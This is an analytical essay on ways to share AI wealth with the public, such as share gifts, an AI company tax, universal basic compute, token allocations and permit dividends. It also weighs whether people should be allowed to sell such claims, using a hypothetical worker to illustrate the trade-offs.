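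Other shareholders will pay for part of the gift, because SpaceX will receive no money for the new shares it issues. Lin calculated that if all of the nearly 70 million accounts qualified, the new shares would reduce every existing owner's stake by about 0.5%. Musk owns about 45% of the company, so he would bear a little under half of that cost as well as the whole cost of his own shares.

Suppose Ana has a ten-year-old daughter with a Trump Account. Cellini notes that the family cannot refuse the shares and would generally have to keep them for the full five years, because the account's childhood period lasts until the end of the year in which the daughter turns 17. Donors therefore decide which company's shares a child receives and when, and the family cannot exchange them for a safer mix of investments during the waiting period.

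Ana's daughter takes control of the account at 18. She can then withdraw money under the rules for traditional individual retirement accounts, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the Senate Republican Leader's *Trump Accounts Are Giving Kids New Opportunities to Get Ahead*. Those rules generally tax withdrawals as income and add a 10% charge before age 59½, with exceptions for expenses such as university costs or a first home.

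Of the schemes now under way, this one gives an individual the strongest legal claim. Once the shares arrive, they belong to the recipient, and neither Musk nor SpaceX can take them back at will. She could sue SpaceX for a dividend it had declared but not paid, though she could not force the directors to declare one. However, even if Musk kept his promise to give another share every year, a child who received 18 annual shares would have stock worth only about $2,300 at November's price.

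### Who made AI's wealth

Unlike a voluntary gift, a compulsory transfer of half a company needs a justification. Sanders argues that AI companies built their products on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and on the creative work of tens of millions of people. His office's summary points out that companies trained AI models on billions of books, videos, songs and photographs, and quotes Altman saying something similar about OpenAI's models. On this argument, the public should own part of the result because it supplied the raw material.

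Thomas Paine made a comparable argument about land in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He held that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race. Farmers deserved the value they added by cultivating land, but that value could not be separated from the land itself, so in his view private ownership rewarded their work while depriving everyone else of a natural inheritance. Paine concluded that landowners owed the community a rent, and that the community's claim to it was "not charity but a right". He proposed a national fund, paid for by a tax on inherited property, that would give every person £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50.

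Paine's reasoning explains why somebody who never wrote a book or worked for an AI company might still be owed money, but it fits AI imperfectly. Fencing a field keeps other people off it, while training a model on a library leaves the books where they were. Ana can point to a different loss, which is that her employer replaced her with a system trained partly on work like hers. That grievance is serious, but bookkeepers have more reason to raise it than people whose jobs are safe.

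The argument also gives little guidance on how much companies owe. Paine claimed only the value of bare land for the public, not the value of improvements. To apply his rule to AI, someone would have to work out how much of a company's value comes from humanity's writing and how much from its chips, engineers and investors' money. Sanders's 50% is a political choice rather than the result of that calculation. The tax would also cover data centres and robotics, where the debt to authors and artists is less direct.

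If the knowledge belonged to humanity, people in other countries also have a claim. Dividing $350 billion a year among everyone alive would give each person about $43 a year. Neither Sanders nor Altman proposes this. A national government may have practical reasons to pay its own citizens first, but those reasons don't follow from the argument about collective knowledge.

DeHaven objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds with revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares in private companies. Sanders in effect replies that the public already has a moral claim to the resource. But even if Paine's argument works, it justifies only compensation, which a government could provide by taxing profits and sending people cheques. Paine himself proposed to pay people in cash and leave the land with its owners. Giving a public commission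 half the votes needs a different justification, such as Sanders's view that people need a way to stop dangerous or harmful uses of AI.

DeHaven also warns that the government cannot regulate a company neutrally while owning part of it. The government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and may prosecute them. If it relied on their dividends to pay every voter, it would have another reason to be lenient with them, since a safety rule that cut profits would also cut the payments. Giving the shares to individuals would not remove this temptation, because voters would still want their shares to do well.

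### Investment, offshoring and valuation

The Sanders tax has the advantage that it cannot discourage investments people have already made, and because companies would pay it in shares, it would not take cash they need for chips or wages. But each company would owe the tax once, including start-ups that reach the $200 million threshold later. A start-up would owe half its stock within 90 days of reaching the threshold, so its founders and backers would know from the beginning that they were working for half the reward. A firm close to the threshold would have a strong reason to stay below it.

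Established companies might also find it harder to raise money if investors feared a second tax. Anthropic received about $78.8 billion from its public share sale in November, according to Vonk. If buyers had been certain a public fund would soon take half the company without paying for it, they would have offered about half as much per share, and Anthropic would have had to sell about twice as many shares to raise the same sum. Such a tax would also hurt the children with SpaceX shares in their Trump Accounts and ordinary savers whose pension funds own AI stocks.

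Altman's tax would be gentler at first. At 2.5% a year, it would take about 27 years to remove half of an original owner's stake, and investors would still get richer if the company's value grew faster than the tax reduced their stake. He acknowledged that companies might respond by returning money to shareholders instead of reinvesting it. He also wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the rate, because voters would be tempted to keep raising it.

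Companies could try to avoid the tax by moving abroad. Under the Sanders bill, a company that left would still owe the tax if its managers still ran it from the United States or if most of its shareholders stayed the same. This would stop an existing company from avoiding the tax by moving only its legal registration, but it would do little about a new laboratory founded abroad. Altman suggested taxing companies according to the proportion of their revenue that came from America, which would be harder to avoid because a company would have to give up American customers.

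Payment in shares solves one valuation problem, because a company can hand over half its shares without anyone having to set a price. The payout is more exposed to changes in share price. SpaceX shares fell about 13%, from $146.03 in mid-October to $127.44 on 25 November. A lasting fall of that size across the whole fund would reduce its value by about $890 billion and the yearly payment by roughly $130 a person. The bill would base the payout on the shares' average value, which would spread such a fall over time but not prevent it. Sanders's office maintains that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but everyone who had come to count on the payments would bear part of the loss.

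The bill would also be hard to apply to companies that do more than AI. According to Leddy, it would make a firm such as Google split its AI operations from the rest within 90 days, after which the two parts could not own each other, lend to each other or share directors. Google uses AI in its search engine, advertising and phones, so somebody would have to decide which part each of these belonged to. Because the public would own half of the AI part and none of the other, Google's existing shareholders would gain from putting as much of the business as possible into the non-AI part.

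## Giving people computing power or AI use

Shares tie Ana to particular companies and their directors' decisions. Several proposals would give her something closer to the machines themselves, a share of compute, which can mean four things. Take Nvidia's H100, a chip that companies use to train and run AI models and that costs about $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Ana could own the chip, have a right to use it for a certain number of hours, have credit to spend on an AI service that runs on it, or receive part of a fee that a company paid the government for permission to build the chip.

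As the chip's owner, she would lose money if it broke or a better one came out, and gain if chips became scarce. If she had a right to hours of computing instead, the operator would be responsible for keeping a working chip available. Credit for AI use would make her depend on the provider's AI model as well as its chips, while a share of the fee would be paid to her in money.

### Owning a chip or using one by the hour

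Trammell and Ho come closest to proposing that the state hand out chips, with an illustration in which it legally transfers equipment to each citizen. The world has far too few AI chips for everyone to have one, and a chip such as the H100 is not much use without a server, cooling and fast connections to other chips. Giving everyone a smaller chip to keep at home would not solve this. Astral Codex Ten points out that small chips are far less useful together than their combined speed suggests, because they have limited memory and there are delays in passing data between them. In practice, Ana would own a fraction of a chip in somebody else's data centre.

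A right to computing hours would at least spare Ana the upkeep. Yue Zhu proposed something like this in *The Case for Universal Basic Computing Power* (2023). Anyone in the world would get a set amount of free computing power, along with up-to-date models and training data, but could use it only for AI research and development. That would help students and small laboratories, but Ana could not use it to fight an eviction or to earn money as a bookkeeper.

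### What an equal share would buy

Suppose instead that everyone in the world had an equal right to time on the world's AI chips, to use as they liked. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the chips companies had bought by then had the combined power of more than 15 million H100s. If the total has since grown to two and a half times that, it is now about 37.5 million. Divided among 8.3 billion people, that is one H100 for every 221 people, or about six and a half minutes a day each. With the January total, each person would get 2.6 minutes a day.

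Ana's six and a half minutes a day on one chip could produce more text than she could read in a day. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that a server with eight H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China, generated about 14,800 tokens a second when running DeepSeek's models. Tokens are the snippets of text AI companies use to measure usage, and each is about three-quarters of an English word. At that speed, Ana's time would produce about 720,000 tokens, or 540,000 words. If she used it to run an AI agent that wrote 80 tokens a second, the agent could work for about two and a half hours. In practice she would get less, because the chip would also have to process everything the agent read, and larger models need more computation for each token.

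The same time is worth very little as income. If an hour on an H100 rents for $2.50, Ana's 40 hours a year would bring in about $99. To match the $20,000 basic income imagined earlier, she would need 8,000 hours a year, nearly a whole H100 running day and night. Having her agent do bookkeeping for customers would not earn her much more for long. If the work paid much more than the chip time cost, other people would rent chips to do the same work, and the price would fall.

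Even $99 assumes that the current owners give up all their chips, which they already use to train models and serve paying customers. A programme that obtained a tenth of the world's capacity would give each person 39 seconds a day. A country with many data centres could give its own residents much more, but one with none would have to rent capacity abroad.

### Credit for AI services

Sam Altman gave the best-known version of universal basic compute in a podcast interview in May 2024. He wondered whether everyone might get a slice of the compute behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, which they could use, resell or donate to a cause such as cancer research. Such a slice falls between a right to computing hours and credit for a service. Ana's slice would lose much of its value if a competitor's model overtook GPT-7, and she would depend on OpenAI to honour it.

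Frazier thinks the idea deserves exploration but objects to giving one private company that much control. Under his alternative, the Token Floor, Congress would create an AI Access Fund and direct the Treasury to buy tokens in bulk from certified AI providers. Every American would get a monthly allocation to spend with any of these providers. He suggests paying for it with a charge on the revenue of large AI developers, or with money from the Universal Service Fund, which already subsidises internet access.

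Frazier uses Maria, an imaginary restaurant owner in Texas, to illustrate the need for a monthly allocation of AI tokens. Her landlord's lawyer used AI to draft an eviction notice, and her insurer used AI to reject her claim, but her free chatbot stops after five exchanges. With the allocation, she could get legal help from one company's model and translation from another's. Because she could take her tokens elsewhere, providers would have some reason to treat her well.

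However, a token is an awkward unit for a public entitlement. A million tokens may cost a few cents from a small model and many dollars from the best one, so the fund would need an exchange rate between models. Price is the obvious basis, but an allocation measured in dollars would be a voucher, which raises the question of why Maria should not get cash instead.

The best argument for giving Maria tokens instead of cash is that she might not be able to buy tokens with the cash when supply is short. Frazier cites reporting that the largest companies get additional tokens first during shortages. If the Treasury had reserved capacity in advance, Maria could use it even when providers were turning small customers away. The case for tokens over cash is much weaker when capacity is plentiful.

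Weeks, who writes a newsletter, makes the opposite complaint about company-run schemes: "You can't pay rent with compute." She also argues that a government payment treats people as citizens, who can vote to change it, while a benefit from OpenAI would treat them as customers. The first objection also applies to the Token Floor, but the second doesn't, because Congress would set the allocation.

Altman has moved towards collective ownership. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that he told The Atlantic in May 2026 that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, and that he favoured universal basic compute or public wealth funds of the kind OpenAI had proposed in April. Ana could use a share of compute as soon as she received it, but a stake in a public fund would benefit her only once the fund paid out.

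### Selling extra compute at auction

In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promises some free AI use for billions of people and a "dynamic auction mechanism" for those who want more. He writes that the auction would guarantee everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable".

But an auction measures value by what people can pay. Suppose Ana needs an hour of compute to contest an eviction and can afford $5, while an advertising firm bids $8. The firm gets the hour, although losing her home would hurt Ana far more than a delay would hurt the firm. If everyone had started with an equal allotment of compute, Ana would have had the hour. She might still have sold it to the firm, but she would have received the $8.

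Zuckerberg's main argument for wide access also supports an equal allotment better than an auction. He asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, and concludes that courts would be fairer if everyone had one. This is persuasive if the lawyers are about equally good. But if more compute buys a more thorough lawyer, a landlord who can outbid his tenant will still have the advantage. Much would then depend on the quality of the free version, which Meta would decide.

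Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, objects that technology companies would own the compute and decide who gets it under Zuckerberg's plan, even though Zuckerberg acknowledges that the amount will always be finite. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together reportedly already own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. Goodman takes Zuckerberg's assurances to mean "trust us", and would rather apply the rules that American regulators have long used for utilities and other concentrated networks.

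One of those rules is common carriage, which requires a company to serve every customer on reasonable and equal terms. It would stop an operator from turning Ana away or favouring its own products over hers. She would still have to pay, so common carriage could not replace an allotment, though it would make one more dependable.

### A share of permit revenue

The most ambitious scheme would give people money rather than chips or AI use. *AI 2040*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Countries would cap the number of robots and the amount of compute that companies could produce, and auction tradable permits. The American government would pay out most of its permit revenue as a Citizen's Dividend.

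The permits would be valuable only because of the cap. If a chip costs $40,000 and a company expects it to earn $100,000 after running costs, the company would pay up to $60,000 for a permit. Without a cap, competitors would keep adding chips until a new one barely covered its cost, and a permit would be worth almost nothing. The dividend therefore depends on governments continuing to restrict production, and in Plan A those restrictions depend on an agreement between rivals.

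The projected payments are very large, but accounts of them differ. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, puts the dividend at $25,000 a person in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* gives $45,000 in 2032 and $1 million by 2035. Paying $1 million to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost $270 trillion a year, more than twice what the world now produces.

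These dividend figures depend on extremely fast economic growth. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox put growth at around 85% in 2032–33, with countries using the permits to limit it to one doubling a year. AI Futures Project does not expect governments to adopt Plan A, but it regards the scenario's effects as predictions of what would happen if they did.

The plan would also give people very different amounts depending on where they live. Benzinga reports that adults outside the United States and China would receive an average of $1,200 a year at first and $10,000 by 2035. By then, an American would receive a hundred times as much.

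*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a survey of ways to share the gains from AI, treats the permits as equivalent to a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. The three economists think the permits have one practical advantage over an ordinary tax: companies would find them harder to evade because they would have to pay before building anything. Ownership would remain concentrated, and Ana would have no machine to use and no vote on what the machines did.

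Permit revenue could also diverge from what the chips earn. A company buys a permit when it builds a chip, but the chip keeps earning money for years afterwards. If companies built fewer new chips, the dividend could fall even while existing chips stayed as profitable as before.

### Why hardware might keep its value

The model that Growiec and colleagues use gives Ana a reason to choose a claim on hardware over a claim on AI software. They write the economy's output as Y = F(K, G(H, AI)), where K is physical capital (machines of every kind, including chips and robots), H is human mental work, and AI is the work of AI software. G combines H and AI into a total amount of thinking, S, and F combines that thinking with the machines. Building a house with a robot, for example, takes both the robot and its instructions.

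As long as some essential tasks need people, human work limits how much the economy can produce. Software becomes plentiful compared with people, so its share of income eventually falls towards zero, and the rest is split between human work and machines. If AI can do every essential task, human work is no longer necessary and its share also falls towards zero.

Machines then become the limit on production, because companies can copy and improve software much faster than they can build factories and chips. When every machine is already busy, another copy of an AI system adds little, but an extra machine can start work immediately. If the owners of software and hardware are paid roughly what each contributes, hardware's share of all income rises towards 100%.

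Growiec and colleagues give an example of F that lets us put numbers on this, Y = [αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ]^(1/θ), where α is the weight on hardware and θ determines how easily one input can replace the other. They assume θ is negative, which makes hardware and thinking complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. With α = 1/2 and θ = −1, for example, the formula simplifies to Y = 2KS/(K + S), and hardware's share of income is S/(K + S). The table below uses these values, keeps hardware fixed at 1 and assumes AI does all the thinking. The last column shows what would happen if θ were 1/2 instead, so that software could replace hardware fairly easily.

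| Amount of AI software | Output | Income from hardware | Income from software | Hardware's share | Hardware's share if θ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 0.17 | 91% | 24% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 0.02 | 99% | 9% |

When software increases tenfold, output rises by 82%, but the total income of software owners falls by two-thirds. A claim to a fixed share of that income would pay Ana less as AI improved.

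Growiec and colleagues think software's share could rise sharply for a while before hardware becomes the bottleneck, especially if AI can operate much of the machinery that already exists. Ana has to pay her rent during those years too, so a claim on software might serve her better at first.

The model also counts all machines together as hardware. If the world had plenty of chips but too few robots, robot owners would collect most of the income, and a claim on chips alone could earn little.

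### What could change the result

The result reverses if software can substitute for hardware. It may be able to, since a better algorithm could let one chip do work that used to take two. In the last column of the table, hardware's share falls to 9%. Ana's hardware would still earn more than before, because output would grow about thirtyfold, but a claim on software would have done far better.

For software's share of income to vanish, software also has to keep growing faster than hardware. Growiec and colleagues assume elsewhere in the paper that machines and total thinking grow at the same rate in the long run. If that remained true after full automation, their formula would give software a constant share. This seems a real weakness, because AI-run factories might eventually build robots and chips very quickly.

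The assumption that owners are paid roughly what their assets contribute is also doubtful. A company with the only model good enough for a job can charge far more than a competitive price, and companies that own only chips would then earn less. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) separates the competitive return on robots from the licence fees that foreign owners of AI collect. In the simulation, those fees are the lasting surplus, and taxes on companies, robots, compute or tokens largely miss them. Wossnig finds that only a levy charged where the income arises can capture them.

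Growiec and Wossnig reach opposite conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about competition. If many companies can offer similar models, customers will not pay much extra for any one of them, and a claim on hardware is better. Plan A would encourage such competition by making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up. If one or two companies stay far ahead, Wossnig's conclusion is more plausible, particularly for a country that has to buy its AI from abroad.

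Chipmakers can also take income that would otherwise go to chip owners by charging high prices. Nvidia has recently kept around three-quarters of its revenue after the direct costs of production. If the price of a chip reflects most of what it will earn, a government that buys one for Ana at the market price has given her an investment with an ordinary return.

The model also omits land and energy. If data centres run short of electricity, power station owners can raise their prices, and some of the income from chips will go to them. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources have historically earned less than 5% of all income, though they accept that this could change.

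Frazier would fund the Token Floor partly with a charge on AI companies' revenue. The model raises a doubt about this funding, because Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on AI software to raise less and less. But much of what customers pay for tokens covers the chips that produce them, so a charge on the whole bill could keep raising money for much longer than a tax on the software alone.

### Chips need replacing

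Even if hardware as a whole came to earn nearly all income, no single chip would earn income for long, partly because chips fail. While training its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 220 interruptions in 54 days from faulty chips or their memory. At that rate, about nine chips in a hundred would cause an interruption each year, although engineers could repair some of them.

Newer chips are usually the bigger problem. They do more work for the same electricity, so the rent an older chip can earn falls until it no longer covers the chip's running costs. Large technology companies generally write off their servers over about five or six years.

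Ana's equal share of the world's chips is one 221st of a $40,000 chip, worth about $181. If the chip lasts five years, she must save $36 a year to replace her share. That is more than a third of the $99 she receives in rent each year, before electricity costs. If she spends all the rent, after five years she will have only a share of the chip's scrap value.

Replacing the chip would preserve Ana's claim, but the claim would still shrink relative to everyone else's. If the world's compute grew to 2.5 times its size each year, a fixed holding would fall to 1/39 of its original share after four years. To keep up, Ana would have to add 1.5 times her existing holding every year. At today's chip price, that would cost about $270 in the first year, nearly three times what the holding earns.

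A right to a fixed number of hours on an H100 would have the same defect, because in ten years an hour on an H100 may be worth almost nothing. Zhu's proposal partly avoids this by requiring that the models and tools supplied with the computing power be kept up to date. Frazier's allocation would let Ana move to newer models as providers released them, but Congress would have to keep adjusting the size of the allocation. Plan A's dividend is pegged to compute, so it would rise with production.

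A company that owns chips normally uses its revenue to replace them before it pays dividends, and it can raise money from investors to expand. Its shareholders therefore don't have to arrange replacements themselves. A government that gave people chips or hours directly would have to arrange them, either by holding back part of the income or by adding new capacity every year.

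## Rules against selling the claim

Sam Altman suggested giving everyone a share of the compute behind a future model and letting people resell it. Growiec and colleagues, writing about universal basic capital, argue that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate their holdings, because otherwise the scheme would stop reducing inequality. Ana could sell her claim for cash at any time under Altman's rule but never under theirs, which would also prevent investors from buying up her neighbours' claims.

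People can be allowed to resell their compute each month and still be barred from selling their claim to future compute. Someone who resells this month's compute still gets next month's, but someone who sells every future month gets no more. Altman himself wanted to stop people from selling their future distributions from his proposed American Equity Fund.

Growiec and colleagues assert their rule rather than derive it from their model. If Ana sells her claim at a fair price, she is as rich as before. Inequality rises if sellers accept too little, spend the money, or miss out on later growth. The case for a ban therefore depends on how often this would happen and whether a sale harms anyone besides the seller.

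### What a ban on sale means in law

Lawyers mostly discuss this question in terms set out in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants Ana's claim has to buy it at a price she accepts. Under a liability rule, somebody can take it without her consent by paying a price that a court or an official sets. Under an inalienability rule, she cannot sell it, even if she and a buyer agree on a price.

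The same asset can fall under all of these rules. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a man can sell his house to a neighbour, the government can take it for a public purpose and compensate him, and he cannot validly sell it while drunk. So a law that stopped Ana from selling her claim would not by itself stop the government from taking it.

Without such a law, giving Ana shares would be much like giving her cash, since she could sell them the same afternoon. Calabresi and Melamed allow for one exception when selling is expensive, because people then tend to keep what they are first given. That would not help much with shares or computing hours, which Ana could probably sell on her phone.

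### Reasons to forbid a sale

Some sales harm people who have no part in them. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a landowner selling to a polluter. The neighbours might be willing to pay him not to sell, but there are too many of them to organise a payment, so a ban may be the most efficient solution. Ana's claim could raise a similar problem if it carried votes. A buyer who collected millions of claims could gain power over everyone, including people who had refused to sell.

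A ban can also protect people from their own later choices. Ana might vote for a ban on sales because she knows she could be tempted to sell in a bad month. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish this from true paternalism, in which other people decide that she would choose badly.

A ban on selling a claim may have a hidden purpose. A town may restrict building to preserve open space, supposedly to benefit the poor, when the main effect is to make suburban homeowners richer. A ban on selling AI shares could likewise benefit the companies' managers, since no outside investor could buy enough votes to replace them.

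In *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights* (1985), Susan Rose-Ackerman argued that restricting sales can make an economy more efficient when sales harm outsiders, when people are poorly informed, or when they cannot coordinate. Poor information is a serious problem here, because nobody knows what a claim on AI will pay in 2050, and a professional buyer is likely to guess better than Ana. Rose-Ackerman also argued that some entitlements, such as the vote, are part of a citizen's responsibilities, and that a democracy would work badly if people could trade them.

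Another objection to sale is that some things are too closely tied to a person to have a price. Radin (1987), in *Market-Inalienability*, distinguished personal property, whose loss harms its owner even if she is paid for it, from fungible property, which money can fully replace. She called a good market-inalienable if people may give it away but not sell it, as with human organs. This argument gives little support to a ban on selling AI shares, which are among the most fungible kinds of property. It would also allow Ana to give her claim away, which Growiec and colleagues would not allow.

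Radin's later *From Babyselling to Boilerplate* discusses another view, that some sales are wrong because they are "desperate exchanges", which people accept only because their alternatives are so bad. That view fits Ana's case much better if she has to sell her claim to pay for an operation. But a ban would remove her least bad option without paying for the operation. Radin recognised this difficulty in 1987, when she wrote that where power is unequal it may be better to allow a limited trade than none.

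*Invaluable Goods*, the economist Kenneth Arrow's review of another book by Radin, argues that the state is not clearly better than individuals at judging which goods are too personal to sell.

### Selling a lifetime claim at a discount

Suppose Ana is 40 and her claim will pay her $5,000 a year for the next 40 years. An investor who can earn 5% elsewhere would value those payments at about $85,800 today. Ana needs money now, and if she would require a 17% return to wait, she values them at only $29,400. If she sells the claim to the investor at any price between those two figures, both will feel better off.

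There is good evidence for a rate as high as 17%. When the US armed forces shrank in the early 1990s, they offered many departing members a choice between a lump sum and yearly payments. Warner and Pleeter, in *The Personal Discount Rate* (2001), found that more than half of the officers and more than 90% of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum, even though the yearly payments were the better deal for anyone who would accept a return of 17%.

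If many investors compete for Ana's claim, the price should rise towards $85,800. If she is in a hurry and finds only one buyer, she might get $35,000, or about 41% of what the claim is worth to him. She would have seven years of payments up front and nothing for the remaining 33 years. The deal would look even worse if AI made the economy grow quickly and the payments rose by 5% a year. The claim would then be worth about $190,000 to the buyer, and Ana might not have known to ask for more.

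Even a low yearly rate of sales can undo an equal distribution over time. If 3% of the remaining holders sold their entire claim each year, 46% of the original holders would have no claim after 20 years.

### Roemer's coupons

The economist John Roemer designed an economy in which people could change their investments but never cash them in. He set out the scheme in *A Future for Socialism* (1994) and again in *Equal Shares* (Roemer, 1996). Ordinary money buys goods such as food and clothes, coupons buy shares in companies, and nobody may exchange one for the other.

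Each citizen receives an equal allotment of coupons on reaching adulthood. She uses them to buy shares in companies, collects dividends in ordinary money and helps to elect some of the companies' directors. If she thinks a company is badly run, she can sell its shares for coupons and buy others. When she dies, her shares and unspent coupons go back to the state, which issues coupons to the next generation. A rich person cannot buy her out because money cannot buy shares.

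Roemer's article in Theoria's *Markets, States and Justice* (1995) discusses a loophole in such rules. Shareholders who cannot sell their shares for cash or leave them to their children have a reason to favour a company that sells its factories and pays out the proceeds as dividends. This leaves the company worthless but turns their shares into cash. A company that owned AI chips could do the same by paying out all its income and never replacing the chips.

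Roemer's answer was to make citizens invest through mutual funds, which pool many people's coupons, and to require each fund to have a balanced mix of ages among its owners. Younger owners would lose out if their fund bought only companies that were depleting their assets. The funds would also protect people from putting all their coupons into one bad company.

The article also tests what happens if people can sell freely. Roemer modelled an economy of rich, middle-income and poor citizens who begin with equal shares in every company. Pollution raises output, and therefore profits, but harms everyone, and citizens decide through politics how much to allow. In one version, people can trade their shares for goods. The poor tend to sell to the rich, who then gain more in profits from pollution than they lose from its harm, so they push for more of it. In the other, people can trade shares only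 for coupons, so ownership stays spread out.

Pollution in Roemer's model was 50% higher when people could sell their claims for goods, assuming the rich had a degree of political influence that he considered not unreasonable. Poor and middle-income citizens were better off under the coupon rule at every level of influence he tried, and the rich were worse off. Roemer thought the same reasoning applied to other practices that raise profits at the public's expense, such as tobacco advertising or dangerously fast assembly lines.

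Everyone in the model is rational and equally well informed. Each poor person gains by selling, given what the others do, but they would all be better off if none could sell. This makes the case for a ban much less paternalistic, and it matches Trammell and Ho's argument that Ana has little reason to keep capital for its effect on the balance of power.

The result is only suggestive, because Roemer calculated it for one set of assumptions and had no general proof. Companies also invested less under the coupon rule, which could be a serious drawback in an economy that has to keep building chips and robots. In *Roemer and Market Socialism*, Wonnell (1998) argued that the scheme would give companies, shareholders and officials perverse incentives, and doubted that it would lead to greener politics.

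### What a ban would cost Ana

Coupons would let Ana leave a badly run company, but they would not help her in an emergency. Suppose she needs $6,000 for an operation. If she could pledge her claim as security, a bank might lend her the money at 8%, and she would pay about $730 in interest over two years. If the law forbids pledging in order to protect her from a bad sale, she might have to borrow at 30% and pay about $2,820 in interest.

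It could hurt her even more if she were dying. A claim that ends at death is worth little to someone with a year to live, who might badly want a lump sum for care or her children. Under Roemer's rules she could neither raise the money nor leave her children the shares.

A cruder ban than Roemer's, one that forbade exchanges as well as sales, would also tie Ana to one asset. If her claim covered a single AI company and a competitor overtook it, she could not switch as her dividends fell. The company's managers would have less to fear too, because shareholders could not drive down the share price by selling. There is little reason to forbid exchanges, since Ana can swap one company's shares for another's without becoming poorer or making anyone else more powerful.

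### Social Security as a working example

The United States has forbidden people to sell their public pensions since it created them in 1935. The Social Security Act bars people from transferring or assigning their right to future payments, and it shields the payments from most creditors and from bankruptcy proceedings. In *Philpott v. Essex County Welfare Board* (1973), the Supreme Court applied this protection to disability benefits that had already reached a bank account.

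Congress has made exceptions that let courts order deductions for child support or alimony and let the federal government collect unpaid taxes from the payments. An ordinary lender cannot collect from the payments, even if the pensioner clearly agreed to it. Once she has received a month's benefit, she can spend it or give it away.

Social Security shows that a country can bar tens of millions of people from selling a lifetime income, and can do so for decades without much public objection. But its payments don't carry votes or fund machines, and recipients cannot choose what the programme invests in. If Ana could not sell, exchange or vote her claim, it would be hard to distinguish from a pension.

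### Partial bans

A government could instead forbid only the most damaging sales. A waiting period, like the one on SpaceX shares in Trump Accounts, gives people time to learn what their claim pays before they set a price. But it doesn't help someone who has an emergency before the period ends, or stop people from selling too cheaply afterward. If everyone's waiting period ends on the same day, a rush of sellers may also push the price down.

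A limit on how much anyone may own deals with concentration directly, but it would have to be strict. If a country issued 300 million equal claims and let each person own up to ten, 30 million people could own them all, leaving the other nine-tenths of the population with none. A limit also excludes the richest buyers, who might have paid Ana more.

Letting people sell only the yearly yield seems more promising. Ana could sell this year's payment or her unused computing hours, but she would still receive next year's. That would raise at most $5,000, which does not cover her operation. If the law let her pledge the next two years' payments, she could raise about $9,300 at 5% interest, and she would receive her full payment again in the third year. The more years she could pledge, the closer this would come to an outright sale.

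In *Limited Inalienability Rules*, Porat and Sugarman (2019) propose letting people sell something but keep the right to change their minds. A seller who did so would return the money and take back what she sold, without penalty, and she could not sign away this right. Their main example is a surrogate mother, who could charge a fee but withdraw up to a certain point. They expect the people hiring her to explain the risks more carefully and pay her generously, so that she is less likely to withdraw.

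The rule would work less well for AI shares, because their price changes all the time. If Ana sold her claim for $60,000, she would return the money and take the claim back if its value doubled, but keep the money if its value halved. The buyer would risk a loss with little chance of a gain, so he would offer her much less. And if she had already spent the money on her operation, she could not return it. A right to withdraw for a few weeks would avoid most of these problems, but it would protect her only from hasty decisions.

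Porat and Sugarman also mention narrower restrictions, such as allowing sales only to certain recipients, requiring official permission or setting a minimum price. A minimum price would deal with the discount most directly. With a minimum of $80,000, Ana could not sell her claim for $35,000. But officials would have to value every kind of claim correctly, and if they set the minimum too high, she would find no buyer.

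The right to income and the right to vote probably need different rules. If Ana sells her income too cheaply, she bears most of the harm herself, so it makes sense to let her sell or pledge some of it when she has a good reason. If she sells her votes, most of the harm falls on other people, and each seller has little reason to take that into account. A government could therefore regulate income sales fairly lightly but be strict about vote sales.

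### One claim for each living person

A ban on sales would achieve little if one person could hold many claims under invented names, or keep collecting payments due to people who have died. Roemer's scheme depends on the state knowing when each citizen comes of age and when she dies. A country with a reliable population register can already do much of this checking. It is harder across borders or where many people have no documents, and AI has made it easier to invent a convincing person online.

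*Personhood Credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) describes a digital credential that lets people prove they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer gives each person at most one. People can use their credential with many services, but the services cannot link a person's activities, even if they share records, and the issuer cannot see where the credential is used. Adler and colleagues expect that several organisations might issue such credentials, so one person could have a few. Having several may be acceptable for social media accounts, but not for a claim worth $5,000 a year.

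The claim could be a digital token that its holder cannot transfer. Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin proposed this kind of token in *Decentralized Society* (2022), mainly for records such as university degrees and memberships. The token stays attached to one account on a blockchain, a shared database that no single company runs. But the software can identify only the account, not the person using it, and research shows that people can evade technical bans on transfer.

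Checking that each holder is a different person does not by itself stop holders from selling their claims. World ID, a project that Altman co-founded, scans people's irises so that nobody can register twice. In May 2023, news outlets reported that buyers in China were paying $30 or less for accounts verified by people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. Each account may still have been registered to a different person, but someone else was using it. World has since introduced face checks, which compare the person using an account with the one who registered it.

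Those sellers sold, for about the price of a few meals, an account that might have brought them future payments. This is weak evidence about how people would treat a valuable claim, because a World ID promised no fixed income and many sellers may have seen no other use for it. But it suggests that people who are short of money will sell if the rules allow it in practice.

### Hidden sales and privacy

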